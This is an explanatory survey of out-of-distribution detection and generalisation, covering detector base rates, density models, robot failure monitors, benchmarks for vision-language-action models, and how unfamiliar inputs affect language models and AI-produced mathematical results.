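If two classifiers both predict "50% cat, 50% dog", their average entropy is 1 bit and their disagreement is zero. If one instead predicts cat with 99% probability and the other predicts dog with 99% probability, their average prediction $\bar p$ is still 50/50, but disagreement accounts for 0.92 bits of its 1 bit of entropy. The first result may come from a blurry photograph, while the second probably comes from an input whose class the training data didn't determine.

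### When OOD inputs are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and has a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct.

In general, if $p$ is the share of inputs that are OOD,

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)\times \text{FPR}}$$

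where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With 1 OOD input in 10, the same detector's alarms would be right 68% of the time, and in a test with equal numbers of both they would be right 95% of the time. AUROC doesn't depend on $p$ at all, so it gives no warning of this problem.

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is OOD and the detector catches 95% of them, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be right. Catching the other 5% would hardly increase the share of alarms that are right. Too many false alarms can make the detector useless in practice. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they cause unnecessary shutdowns or teach operators to disregard alerts.

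### Density models that prefer another dataset

A system that flags inputs with low density can miss unfamiliar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) reports that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to its own training images.

Other researchers have reproduced the result many times. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reproduces it with a continuous normalising flow, a model that learns a reversible path from random noise to images and can therefore calculate a density for any image. The table gives the AUROC of this density and of three attempts to improve on it.

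| Trained on | OOD images | Low density | Typicality | Density corrected for complexity | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

An AUROC of 0.105 is far worse than chance. If we pick one house number and one CIFAR-10 test image at random, the house number has the higher density about nine times out of ten. When the model is trained on house numbers instead and CIFAR-10 images are the out-of-distribution inputs, density separates the two almost perfectly.

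Researchers disagree about why. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed it to typicality: in high dimensions, the densest region can contain almost none of the samples. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attributed it to errors in the models' estimates. Others argue that the density depends mostly on low-level features that the datasets share, and hardly at all on what the picture shows. Serrà and colleagues found that simple images, which compress into small files, get high densities. Bomatter and colleagues' model likewise gave its highest densities to simple images with plain backgrounds. But correcting for file size made detection worse for the model trained on faces, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation.

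Their own method, the noise test, runs the model backwards to turn an image into noise. For an image from the training distribution, the result should look like 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so they check whether the values follow that distribution and whether they form patterns across the image. The test did much better than density overall, though it was still poor at distinguishing faces from CIFAR-10 images. It also wrongly flagged some CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds as out of distribution, because the model did not turn those backgrounds into proper noise.

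A more basic difficulty is that a better model of the training data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. The training inputs have a mean of 0 and the OOD inputs have a mean of 2. A perfect density model of the training inputs has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred at −100 fits the training inputs very badly but reaches 0.92, because it assigns lower likelihood to inputs further to the right, which is where the OOD inputs happen to be.

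### Do classifier-based detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier have a similar flaw that no adjustment to the score can remove. Low confidence shows that the classifier doesn't clearly favor one label, and a large feature distance shows that its internal features are unusual, but neither is the same as the input coming from another distribution.

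In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then tested on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs as out of distribution with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The task had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely.

To see how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear "oracle" classifier on features from both ImageNet and an OOD dataset, though a real detector would never have the OOD data. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder OOD dataset from ImageNet, and its AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible, which seems slightly too strong, since a linear classifier can only draw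 flat boundaries and a more flexible one might do better.

A second part of the error came from features irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them without knowing what they want to detect.

A classifier can be unsure about in-distribution inputs and confident about OOD ones, so its confidence doesn't reliably separate the two. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD images, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. The networks were also about as confident on images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on ordinary photographs.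 Across 14 networks, with thresholds that flagged 5% of in-distribution images, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of the OOD images on average. Valdenegro-Toro shows the same overlap for handwritten digits, where a network trained on them is very uncertain about some digits but not about some pictures of clothing.

The usual remedies have problems too:

- Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about which model is right. More training data reduces that uncertainty, including on OOD inputs. In one test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.
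- Engineers can add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice.
- They can also train the network to be unsure about a large set of outlier images. This improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on images that had merely changed in style or quality.

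The best defence of these detectors is that no detector can answer Li and colleagues' question without more information. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which requires some description of that distribution. They also concede that in fields such as autonomous driving, the OOD inputs will be different each time. A detector that has only the training data must use a stand-in, and confidence is easy to compute and often beats chance. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

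Some of the failures also matter less if the aim is to avoid mistakes. A detector that flags a familiar photograph with several objects in it is wrong about the distribution, but the classifier's single label for the photograph may well be questionable. The failure on the dogs still matters, because the network had no label for them and got every one wrong, yet their features looked normal. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an input is familiar, even when a high score is a good reason to be careful.

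### Detecting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging detectors by how well they catch a model's errors. A detector can do poorly by this measure even if it catches every unfamiliar input. On their photographs at the first brightness step, a perfect detector of brightening would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one. If the test also included an equal number of original images, the detector would miss the network's errors on those, about a quarter of all the errors.

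Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect OOD detectors like this for 27 datasets and two networks. When the OOD images came from new classes, the networks got all of them wrong, so the detectors never rejected a correct answer. The detectors still missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. They missed a larger share of the errors when the OOD images were altered images.

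They then compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the test was for unfamiliar inputs or for errors. Engineers who choose a detector by its OOD results may pick the wrong one for catching errors. The same scores can serve both purposes, so switching mainly means changing the test. A simple detector that draws a box around the features of the training images also caught 77% of errors instead of 75% when the researchers left out training images that the network had mislabelled.

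Testing how well a detector catches a model's errors requires the right answer for every test input, and the result depends on which inputs the test includes. A detector that catches most errors on brightened photographs may still do badly on photographs taken in fog.

### Alarms during a robot's run

A robot's monitor has to work with a stream of inputs. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which the monitor computes a score from everything observed so far and the detection time is the first moment the score exceeds a threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold at any point in a successful run, the whole run counts as a false alarm.

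A threshold that looks strict for one camera frame can be loose for a whole run. If each frame had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding it, 63% of 1,000-frame runs would contain a false alarm. Real frames aren't independent, so the crossings cluster, like the large offsets in the driving log. This reduces the number of separate alarms, but it also makes thousands of frames from ten runs much less informative about rare events than thousands of independent frames would be.

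Some monitors smooth the score to ignore brief spikes, which makes them slower to react. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) smooths one of its scores by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one at each update. A single spike then moves the score by only a tenth as much, but after a lasting jump the smoothed score needs seven updates to get halfway to the new level. *VLA-FAIL* combines this score with an unsmoothed feature distance, which can react sooner.

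### A monitor that sends the robot back

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan et al., 2026) introduces a monitor for policies that plan several actions ahead. The policy makes a new plan at every step, and the monitor's score is the average squared difference between the new plan and the previous one where they overlap. In familiar states the two plans should nearly agree, so a sudden change suggests that something unexpected has happened. The threshold is the 99.9th percentile of the scores in ten successful runs, so the method needs no examples of failure.

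The researchers tested it on a real two-armed robot with six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer. On average it flagged 92% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. A Mahalanobis score flagged 81% of the failures but also 65% of the successes, apparently because the features drift even when nothing is wrong. The new monitor did worst on the towel-folding task, where it flagged half of the failures.

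After an alarm, the robot moves its arms back to the latest suitable checkpoint, such as the position just after a successful grasp, then discards its old plan and tries again. A vision-language model picks out these checkpoints beforehand from videos of the demonstrations. This method raised the average success rate from 67% to 80%. When a person interfered with the objects in every run until some step failed, it raised the rate from 18% to 77%. The robot succeeded in only 21% of these disturbed runs if it backed up just until the score returned to normal, instead of returning to a checkpoint.

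Without interference, about a third of the runs failed, so roughly 96% of the monitor's alarms would be right. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the detection rates stayed the same, about 4% of alarms would be right. The method also assumes a clear path back to the checkpoint, but a walking robot can't always return to an earlier pose. Munn and colleagues' humanoid instead stops safely, falls in a controlled way or tries to recover. On the real robot, their monitor flagged 56 of 63 runs with faults or disturbances and 1 of 15 normal runs.

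### Is the alarm early enough to be useful?

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a failing robot remains recoverable. The researchers saved the state of a simulated robot throughout each run, then restarted it many times from each saved state. For one policy, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state from which the policy would probably have succeeded if it had just continued. Allowing a short scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, may release its grip and pulls back, raised this to 34. The last recoverable state in those runs typically came around step 64 of 220, but a monitor that checked for lack of progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

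Even a timely alarm has to be worth its cost. If the robot responds by stopping and starting again, the highest false positive rate at which the monitor still pays off is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR} \times \text{saving per caught failure}}{\text{cost per false alarm}}$$

where $p$ is now the share of runs that fail. In this experiment 13.7% of runs failed and the monitor caught 88% of them. Stopping a failure early saved time worth about 0.09 of a reset, while a false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, including the repeated attempt. The break-even rate was therefore 1%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. A perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford only 2.0–3.3% false alarms across the two main policies tested.

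These figures depend on how bad a failure is. Every failure in the simulations was a run that reached its time limit, so catching one saved only time. If failures broke the robot or hurt someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable. The time limit also distorted AUROC, the usual measure of quality, since a score that only counted steps got a perfect 1.000 over whole runs. The figures also depend on how the system responds to an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, although none of the monitors clearly beat leaving the robot alone on the two main policies.

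## What is out of distribution for robots trained on broad data?

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the lemon on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually start with a model that has learned from web data to connect pictures and text, train it to copy demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they care about. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenVLA, which learned from more than 900,000 robot demonstrations.

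The robot data is still small compared with the web data, so a model can be familiar with an object from photographs but not with picking it up. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup isn't enough to work out how to grip it.

### Looks, words and movements

A test can be unfamiliar to a VLA in at least three ways. In a *visual* shift, the scene looks different but a demonstrated movement would still work, for example when there is an extra object next to the plate. In a *semantic* shift, the instruction has new wording but the same meaning, such as "set the lemon on the dish". In a *behavioural* shift, the task needs a movement that no demonstration contains, perhaps because the lemon is at the other end of the table.

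These labels describe what a task requires, but they are a poor guide to its difficulty. For example, moving the camera is a visual shift, because the robot and the lemon stay where they were and the same arm movement still works. But the lemon now appears elsewhere in the image, so a policy that has learned to turn image positions into arm movements may reach for the wrong spot.

### Comparing a test task with the training data

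Researchers often call a test task "unseen" without checking how much it differs from the training data. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) introduces RADAR, a method that checks this automatically. A task is in distribution if at least one training demonstration matches it in both appearance and movement. If none matches in both but at least one matches in movement, the task requires visual generalisation. If none matches in movement, it requires behavioural generalisation. RADAR does not cover changes that affect only the wording of the instruction.

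The method first runs the starting image and instruction of every demonstration through an existing VLA and records the VLA's internal activations as a list of numbers. It uses these lists to retrieve the demonstrations closest to the test task. A vision-language model then compares each retrieved demonstration with the test task, lists differences such as object position or shape, and decides whether the same movement would work.

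The researchers tested RADAR on three families of tasks for a two-armed robot and built the training sets so that the right answers were known. RADAR retrieved 20 demonstrations per task, and over 96% of the retrieved sets contained a matching demonstration when one was needed. The table gives the accuracy of the final labels with the best vision-language model for each family. Guessing would score about 33%.

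| Task family | In distribution | Visual | Behavioural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 94.9% | 82.7% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Unzipping a lunch bag | 93.8% | 71.4% | 54.0% | 72.8% |
| Folding a dress | 100% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 64.3% |

Retrieval worked well, so most of the errors came from the comparison. The vision-language models tended to miss subtle differences, such as a rotated lunch bag or a slightly larger dress, so in the two harder families RADAR often wrongly indicated that one of the demonstrated movements would work. RADAR also compares only starting images and instructions, so it can miss differences that appear during the task, for example when a part has to fit precisely into a hole.

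RADAR's definition ignores frequency, so one matching demonstration in a million puts a task in distribution, although that demonstration has almost no effect on the training average. The definition is also strict about movement. When Gao and colleagues applied RADAR to 35 benchmark tasks and Bridge V2, a large public dataset, none of the retrieved Bridge V2 demonstrations had exactly the movement that a test task needed. By this standard, nearly every new task may be behaviourally out of distribution, so it would help to know how much the required movement differs from the demonstrated ones.

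### One change at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a benchmark that measures the effect of each kind of change separately. It takes tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and alters one of seven things at a time. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 altered tasks, between 1,076 and 1,601 for each kind of change. Under the standard protocol, a model trains only on the original tasks and attempts each altered one once.

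The table compares four models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for its own model, w²VLA, and for π0.5, a widely used VLA with broad robot training. The results for Leap-VLA come from *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). OpenVLA-OFT is one of the models in the original benchmark paper.

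| What changed | w²VLA | π0.5 | Leap-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 96.1% | 53.5% | 88.7% |
| Background | 87.5% | 95.2% | 55.6% | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 88.1% | 86.7% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| Wording | 88.6% | 86.5% | 70.2% | 79.5% |
| Object layout | 67.3% | 86.0% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| Robot's starting position | 59.9% | 76.6% | 68.4% | 31.9% |
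| Camera view | 9.8% | 72.0% | 77.2% | 56.4% |

Changes in lighting, background and sensor noise lowered w²VLA's score by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. With one run per altered task, each score has a standard error of about one point, so chance could explain most of these losses. The drops to 67.3% with new layouts and 9.8% with new camera views are too large to be due to chance. The model finds the target object's position in the image and learns which arm movement goes with it, but this link holds only for the training camera.

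w²VLA is not a typical broadly trained VLA, however. It trained only on LIBERO demonstrations, though it uses image and text encoders that others had already trained, and in this test the simulator told it where the objects were. Rewording cost it nothing, but this also says little about the policy, because a separate planner turned each reworded instruction back into the same short command. π0.5, with its much broader training, lost 25 points rather than 79 when the camera changed. Its largest losses still came from the camera and the robot's starting position.

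Leap-VLA shows the reverse pattern, doing better than the other three with new camera views but losing about 40 points when the lighting or background changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that it relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. A model's design and training can therefore change which shifts reduce its performance most.

A model can also handle one geometric change well and another badly. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that succeeded on 96.2% of tasks when the robot started in a new position, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, but on only 60.9% with new camera views and 58.4% with new layouts. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to a local frame that it infers from camera images, instead of in fixed world coordinates. It succeeded on 82.1% of tasks with new layouts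 and 98.3% with new lighting, but 69.7% with new camera views.

Changes in geometry seem to matter more than changes in appearance for most of these models. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier benchmarks. But the comparison depends on how large a change the designers of a benchmark chose. A small enough camera movement would presumably reduce performance less than turning off the lights, and there is no common scale for camera rotation and brightness.

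Training on varied tasks can make a robot model much better at handling one kind of change without helping it handle another. A version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on altered LIBERO-Plus tasks scored 92.8% with new camera views, up from the original model's 56.4%. With new starting positions, it scored 30.3%, slightly below the original's 31.9%.

### Does the robot follow the instruction?

Morgan and colleagues tested rewording on 28 simulated one-arm and two-arm tasks. They trained two kinds of policy, π0.5 and ACT, on 100 demonstrations per task and ran each task 200 times under each change. ACT is smaller than π0.5 and had no broad robot training beforehand.

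Rewording the instructions lowered π0.5's success rate by 19.16 on the one-arm tasks and 24.0 on the two-arm tasks, apparently in percentage points. These averages leave out tasks with an original success rate below 10%, so the two-arm drop can be larger than π0.5's original success rate of 12.6% across all two-arm runs. The paper also gives a relative drop of 63.6% for the two-arm tasks. A drop from about 38% to 14% on the remaining tasks would fit both figures.

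For comparison, removing the instruction altogether cost π0.5 72.2% of its two-arm successes, only a little more than rewording it.

ACT lost less than one point when the researchers reworded the instruction, and almost nothing when they replaced it with random words or with the instruction for a different task. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores language. The objects on the table probably reveal which task to do, so a policy can succeed without using the words. Such a policy looks robust to rewording, but nobody can tell it to do a different task with the same objects.

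When the robot is given another task's instruction, a lower score can mean that it followed that instruction. ACT's score hardly changed in this test, so the researchers must still have been measuring success at the original task. π0.5 lost 87.8% of its two-arm successes, but a robot that did exactly what the new instruction said would have lost nearly all of them.

A better test keeps the scene the same and changes the goal. Yang and colleagues report results from LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark based on LIBERO. In one example, the robot is trained to put a wine bottle on a rack, then tested on putting it on the stove.

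| Model | Same goal, new wording | Same scene, new goal |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 0.8% |
| OpenVLA | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Leap-VLA | 85.7% | 20.4% |

The high scores in the first column are therefore weak evidence that these models understand the instructions. Still, a new goal can require a new movement as well as attention to the words, so the low scores don't show that the models ignore language completely.

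Tsagkas and colleagues separated these two explanations with a real robot arm. In one experiment they trained policies to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm, with 16 demonstrations of each. They then asked the robot to rotate the banana, which was a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar movement.

Across four such experiments, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the trained combinations and 38.2% on the swapped ones. Each run earned up to three points, one each for choosing the right object, making the right movement and finishing the task. A robot that always chose the right object but then made the wrong movement would score 33%, and π0.5 mostly did this. In the demonstrations, the object always predicted the movement, so the policy could learn to choose the movement from the object and ignore the verb. w²VLA processes the object and the movement separately,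 and during training it often has to act without detailed image features. It scored 91.7% on the swapped combinations.

A VLA may also act when it should do nothing. Yang and colleagues gave simulated robots instructions that named objects missing from the scene. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations moved other objects in almost every run. Adding 240 training episodes in which the right response was to stay still reduced this movement, but the robot still moved in about 41% of video frames. It stayed still after the researchers also trained the model to describe the scene and judge whether it matched the instruction. The policy still completed all 20 test runs in which the instruction was possible.

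### Several changes at once

In a new kitchen, the lighting, layout and camera height may all differ from those in training. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs on 270 simulated scenarios, first without such changes and then with several at once.

Without them, the models succeeded on average in 32.9% of runs on tasks that the benchmark calls in distribution and 7.2% on those it calls out of distribution. The first group contains new tasks whose objects, layouts and instructions follow the same rules as LIBERO's. Tasks in the second group break those rules, for example with new kinds of object or new combinations of steps. One model, whose developers report a 99.1% success rate on LIBERO, succeeded in 12.3% of runs on the first group and 0.9% on the second. π0.5 did much better than the others, with 64.1% on the first group and 45.5% on the second.

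The low scores on the first group show how much the definition matters. RADAR could label some of these tasks as behavioural generalisation, because an object in a new position may need a new movement even if the position is within the usual range.

A retention score of 100 means that a model performs as well with disturbances as without them. The average score was 16.5 when noise in the robot's movements was combined with a different starting position. It was 8.5 with a combination of four changes, including the camera's height and the size of the target object, and 2.9 with a combination of eight.

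Xiao and colleagues picked settings to which two of the models were sensitive, then chose combinations that badly hurt both, so these numbers don't describe a typical kitchen. The scores also don't prove that the changes make each other worse. If each of eight changes alone left 64% of a model's successes and their effects multiplied, only 2.8% would remain.

Training a robot on single changes seems to prepare it only partly for combinations. Fine-tuning π0.5 on single changes from LIBERO-Plus raised its retention score under the four-change combination by 10.9 points, while fine-tuning it on similar combinations raised the score by 31.8 points with fewer demonstrations. The test used only 11 scenarios, chosen because every model had failed them at first.

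It is also unclear how closely any of these simulated results match results on real robots. Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their tasks on a real arm with ACT. Simulation was a mediocre predictor of the success rate, but a better predictor of the fraction of it that remained after each change. That fraction differed between simulation and the real arm by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

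### How unfamiliar are the recent successes?

Some recent robots perform far better than these averages. Yang and colleagues report success rates of 70% to 100% on four real robots, across seven tasks such as sorting blocks and packing a box. The cameras had the same layout as in training, so the robots did not face one of the changes that hurt many VLAs most.

New robot bodies are another test of generalisation. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes transferring skills from one body to another as incredibly difficult. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models, released in July 2026, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours, but that the robots are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. If adapting involves training on data from the new machine,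 this shows that the models can learn a new body quickly, but doesn't show that they can control one they have never encountered.

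## What is out of distribution for a language model?

Like a VLA, a language model learns in stages from different data, so an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Engineers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, and adjust it further using human preferences or automatic checks of its answers. If this last stage uses reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text, so the distribution of that text shifts as the model changes.

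### Familiar to one stage and new to another

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give each stage $k$ its own distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$. An input $x$ is out of distribution for that stage if it is unlikely under $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$ in some specified sense, for example if

$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

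where $\tau_k$ is a threshold for that stage. The input counts as OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for any stage that matters to the task.

Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. The pretraining data may include plenty of similar text, while the fine-tuning instructions all looked different. If the model responds badly, it has probably failed to follow the instruction, and more programming knowledge wouldn't help.

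Anyone using the definition still has to choose a sense of "unlikely", with all the difficulties that density has, and decide which training stages matter. The stages together produce a single set of weights, so it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

Outsiders usually can't apply the definition, because developers rarely publish their training data. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had this problem when testing models that answer questions about images. It looked instead for objects that training probably neglects, such as a background object unrelated to the main scene or a common object in an odd form. It used models that score how well a caption fits an image to select candidates, which people then checked. Ten vision-language models did notably worse on these objects, even when the categories were common. But the method selects objects that some models already match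 poorly with their names, so part of the drop comes from the selection itself, and "hard to recognise" might describe these objects as well as "out of distribution" does.

### Typos in a world without typos

Researchers can train a small model themselves to be sure that an input is unfamiliar to it. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, though they don't report a count. They added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words in new stories, keeping each word's length the same. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the software split up a word.

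They examined the model's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of features, most of them switched off at any moment. This one turned 512 numbers into 4,096 possible features. The number of different features that switched on during a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word had a typo, the count in one middle layer was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

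Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts in the language model. However, the autoencoder had also learned only from clean stories, so some of them may come from its own trouble with unfamiliar activity. Either way, the count responds to the shift, which is enough for a detector. Their detection score adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error to a sum over the features,

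$$\sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $p_i$ is how often it was active in training. A feature that was active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, while one that was active half the time adds nothing.

The researchers also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and gave it to larger models.

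| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

These are small or older models, and the result is harder to interpret. Web text is full of typos, so a misspelt word is hardly new to a model trained on it, although a misspelt exam question may be rarer. The first drop is also oddly large. GPT-4o mini scored 68.8% with typos in 75% of words, so fifteen times as many typos lowered its score by less than twice as much. Something besides the number of typos may explain part of the drop at 5%.

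### New answers to old questions

Whether an input is unfamiliar doesn't depend on whether anyone has found the answer. The invariant subspace problem is an example. It concerns spaces such as the set of infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. Operators on this space are linear rules that turn each list into another without stretching any list by more than a fixed factor. The problem is whether every such operator must map some smaller closed subspace, other than zero alone, into itself.

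On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. One of its internal Claude models had constructed an operator with no such subspace. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable proof in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and the proof passed three separate proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

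The correct answer can't have been in the training data as an established result, since nobody had proved it. But the question had been in print for decades, and so had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces, which the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Read built in the 1980s. In *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces*, Enflo (2023) claimed that every such operator has an invariant subspace, the opposite of what is now proved. A model's mathematical training data very probably included the question, and may well have included the wrong answer.

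So we can't tell from the new result whether the question was out of distribution, and by most definitions it probably wasn't. Conversely, a story with a typo in every word is unfamiliar to the TinyStories model, although there is nothing new to discover in it.

A language model can produce something new by combining familiar ideas. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes mathematical results in which AI models combined ideas from different areas. It contrasts these results with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial mapping can undo another. That counterexample is simple, and the hard part seems to have been finding it among an enormous number of candidates.

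The number of combinations also makes exact novelty a poor test of whether a text is out of distribution. If each of 20 steps in an argument had ten sensible continuations, there would be $10^{20}$ possible arguments, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Nearly every long text is therefore new, much as nearly every ImageNet test photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training images.

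Training can even discourage a correct answer. Anthropic reports that Claude at first doubted its new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, but reached it after some encouragement. The company suggests that Claude may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited.

### Does step-by-step reasoning fail outside the training distribution?

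In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a model's written reasoning works only near its training distribution. They trained small models from scratch on invented puzzles that transform strings of letters, so they knew what the training data contained. Performance broke down when the puzzles needed new transformations, had a different length or came in a different format. The models sometimes wrote plausible steps that led to wrong answers. A little fine-tuning on the new puzzles restored much of the lost performance, which the researchers took as a sign that the fine-tuning had merely widened the training distribution.

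Like the typo test, this experiment is strong because its test inputs really are unfamiliar to the model. It also shares that test's weakness, because a small model's failure on strings of a new length is good evidence about that model but weak evidence about a large one. The small model has seen only letter puzzles, so it has had little chance to learn anything general about reasoning, while a large model has practised on many kinds of problem.

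Current results rule out the broad reading, in which written reasoning can only repeat arguments from the training data. Anthropic says that an unreleased Claude model found the zeta-function result, a new lower bound, in two sessions totaling 31 million output tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes). The argument builds on important earlier work but adds a step missing from that work. This result and the invariant subspace proof show that a model can reason at great length and reach a correct result that nobody had written down.

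These successes aren't evidence against the narrower claim that reasoning becomes less reliable as inputs move away from the training data, because nobody outside the company can measure how far the problems were from that data, and a few successes don't give a failure rate. The typo test gives the claim some support. GPT-5-thinking-nano reasons before it answers, and most of its written reasoning seemed to identify the typos, but they still lowered its score by nearly five points.

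### Can an agent escape the limits of its training?

A language-model *agent* works over many turns, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Wang and colleagues argue that agents are necessary because some inputs can't be handled by adjusting the model alone. They describe two kinds of such inputs. A question about yesterday's news needs information that isn't in the weights, and multiplying two twenty-digit numbers needs more precision than a network can reliably supply. An agent can look up the news and use a calculator for the multiplication.

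The practical advice is sensible, and the example of yesterday's news is hard to dispute. The theory adds less than it seems to. The abstract claims a proof that this ceiling exists, but the paper only sketches an argument. The paper also describes its proposition that external resources extend what a system can handle as "tautological by design", and it includes no new experiments.

Wang and colleagues define "out of distribution" by how unlikely an input is, but in the multiplication example they seem to use it for whatever the model can't do. Requests for long multiplications may be quite common in the training data, in which case a model that gets them wrong is failing on a familiar input.

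Under their definition, an agentic system must diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose between adjusting its model and doing something else, use an outside resource, and check the result. They accept that many existing systems don't meet all four conditions, so the success of search or proof checkers is only indirect evidence for the full design. They also concede that agents introduce new failures, including mistakes that accumulate over many steps.

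### The work so far as a state

An agent is a controller, like the one that steers the lane-keeping car. Its policy is the model, its action is the next message or command, and its state includes the whole conversation so far, part of which the agent wrote. If it opens the wrong file and reasons at length about the wrong bug, the file's contents and that reasoning become input to its next decision.

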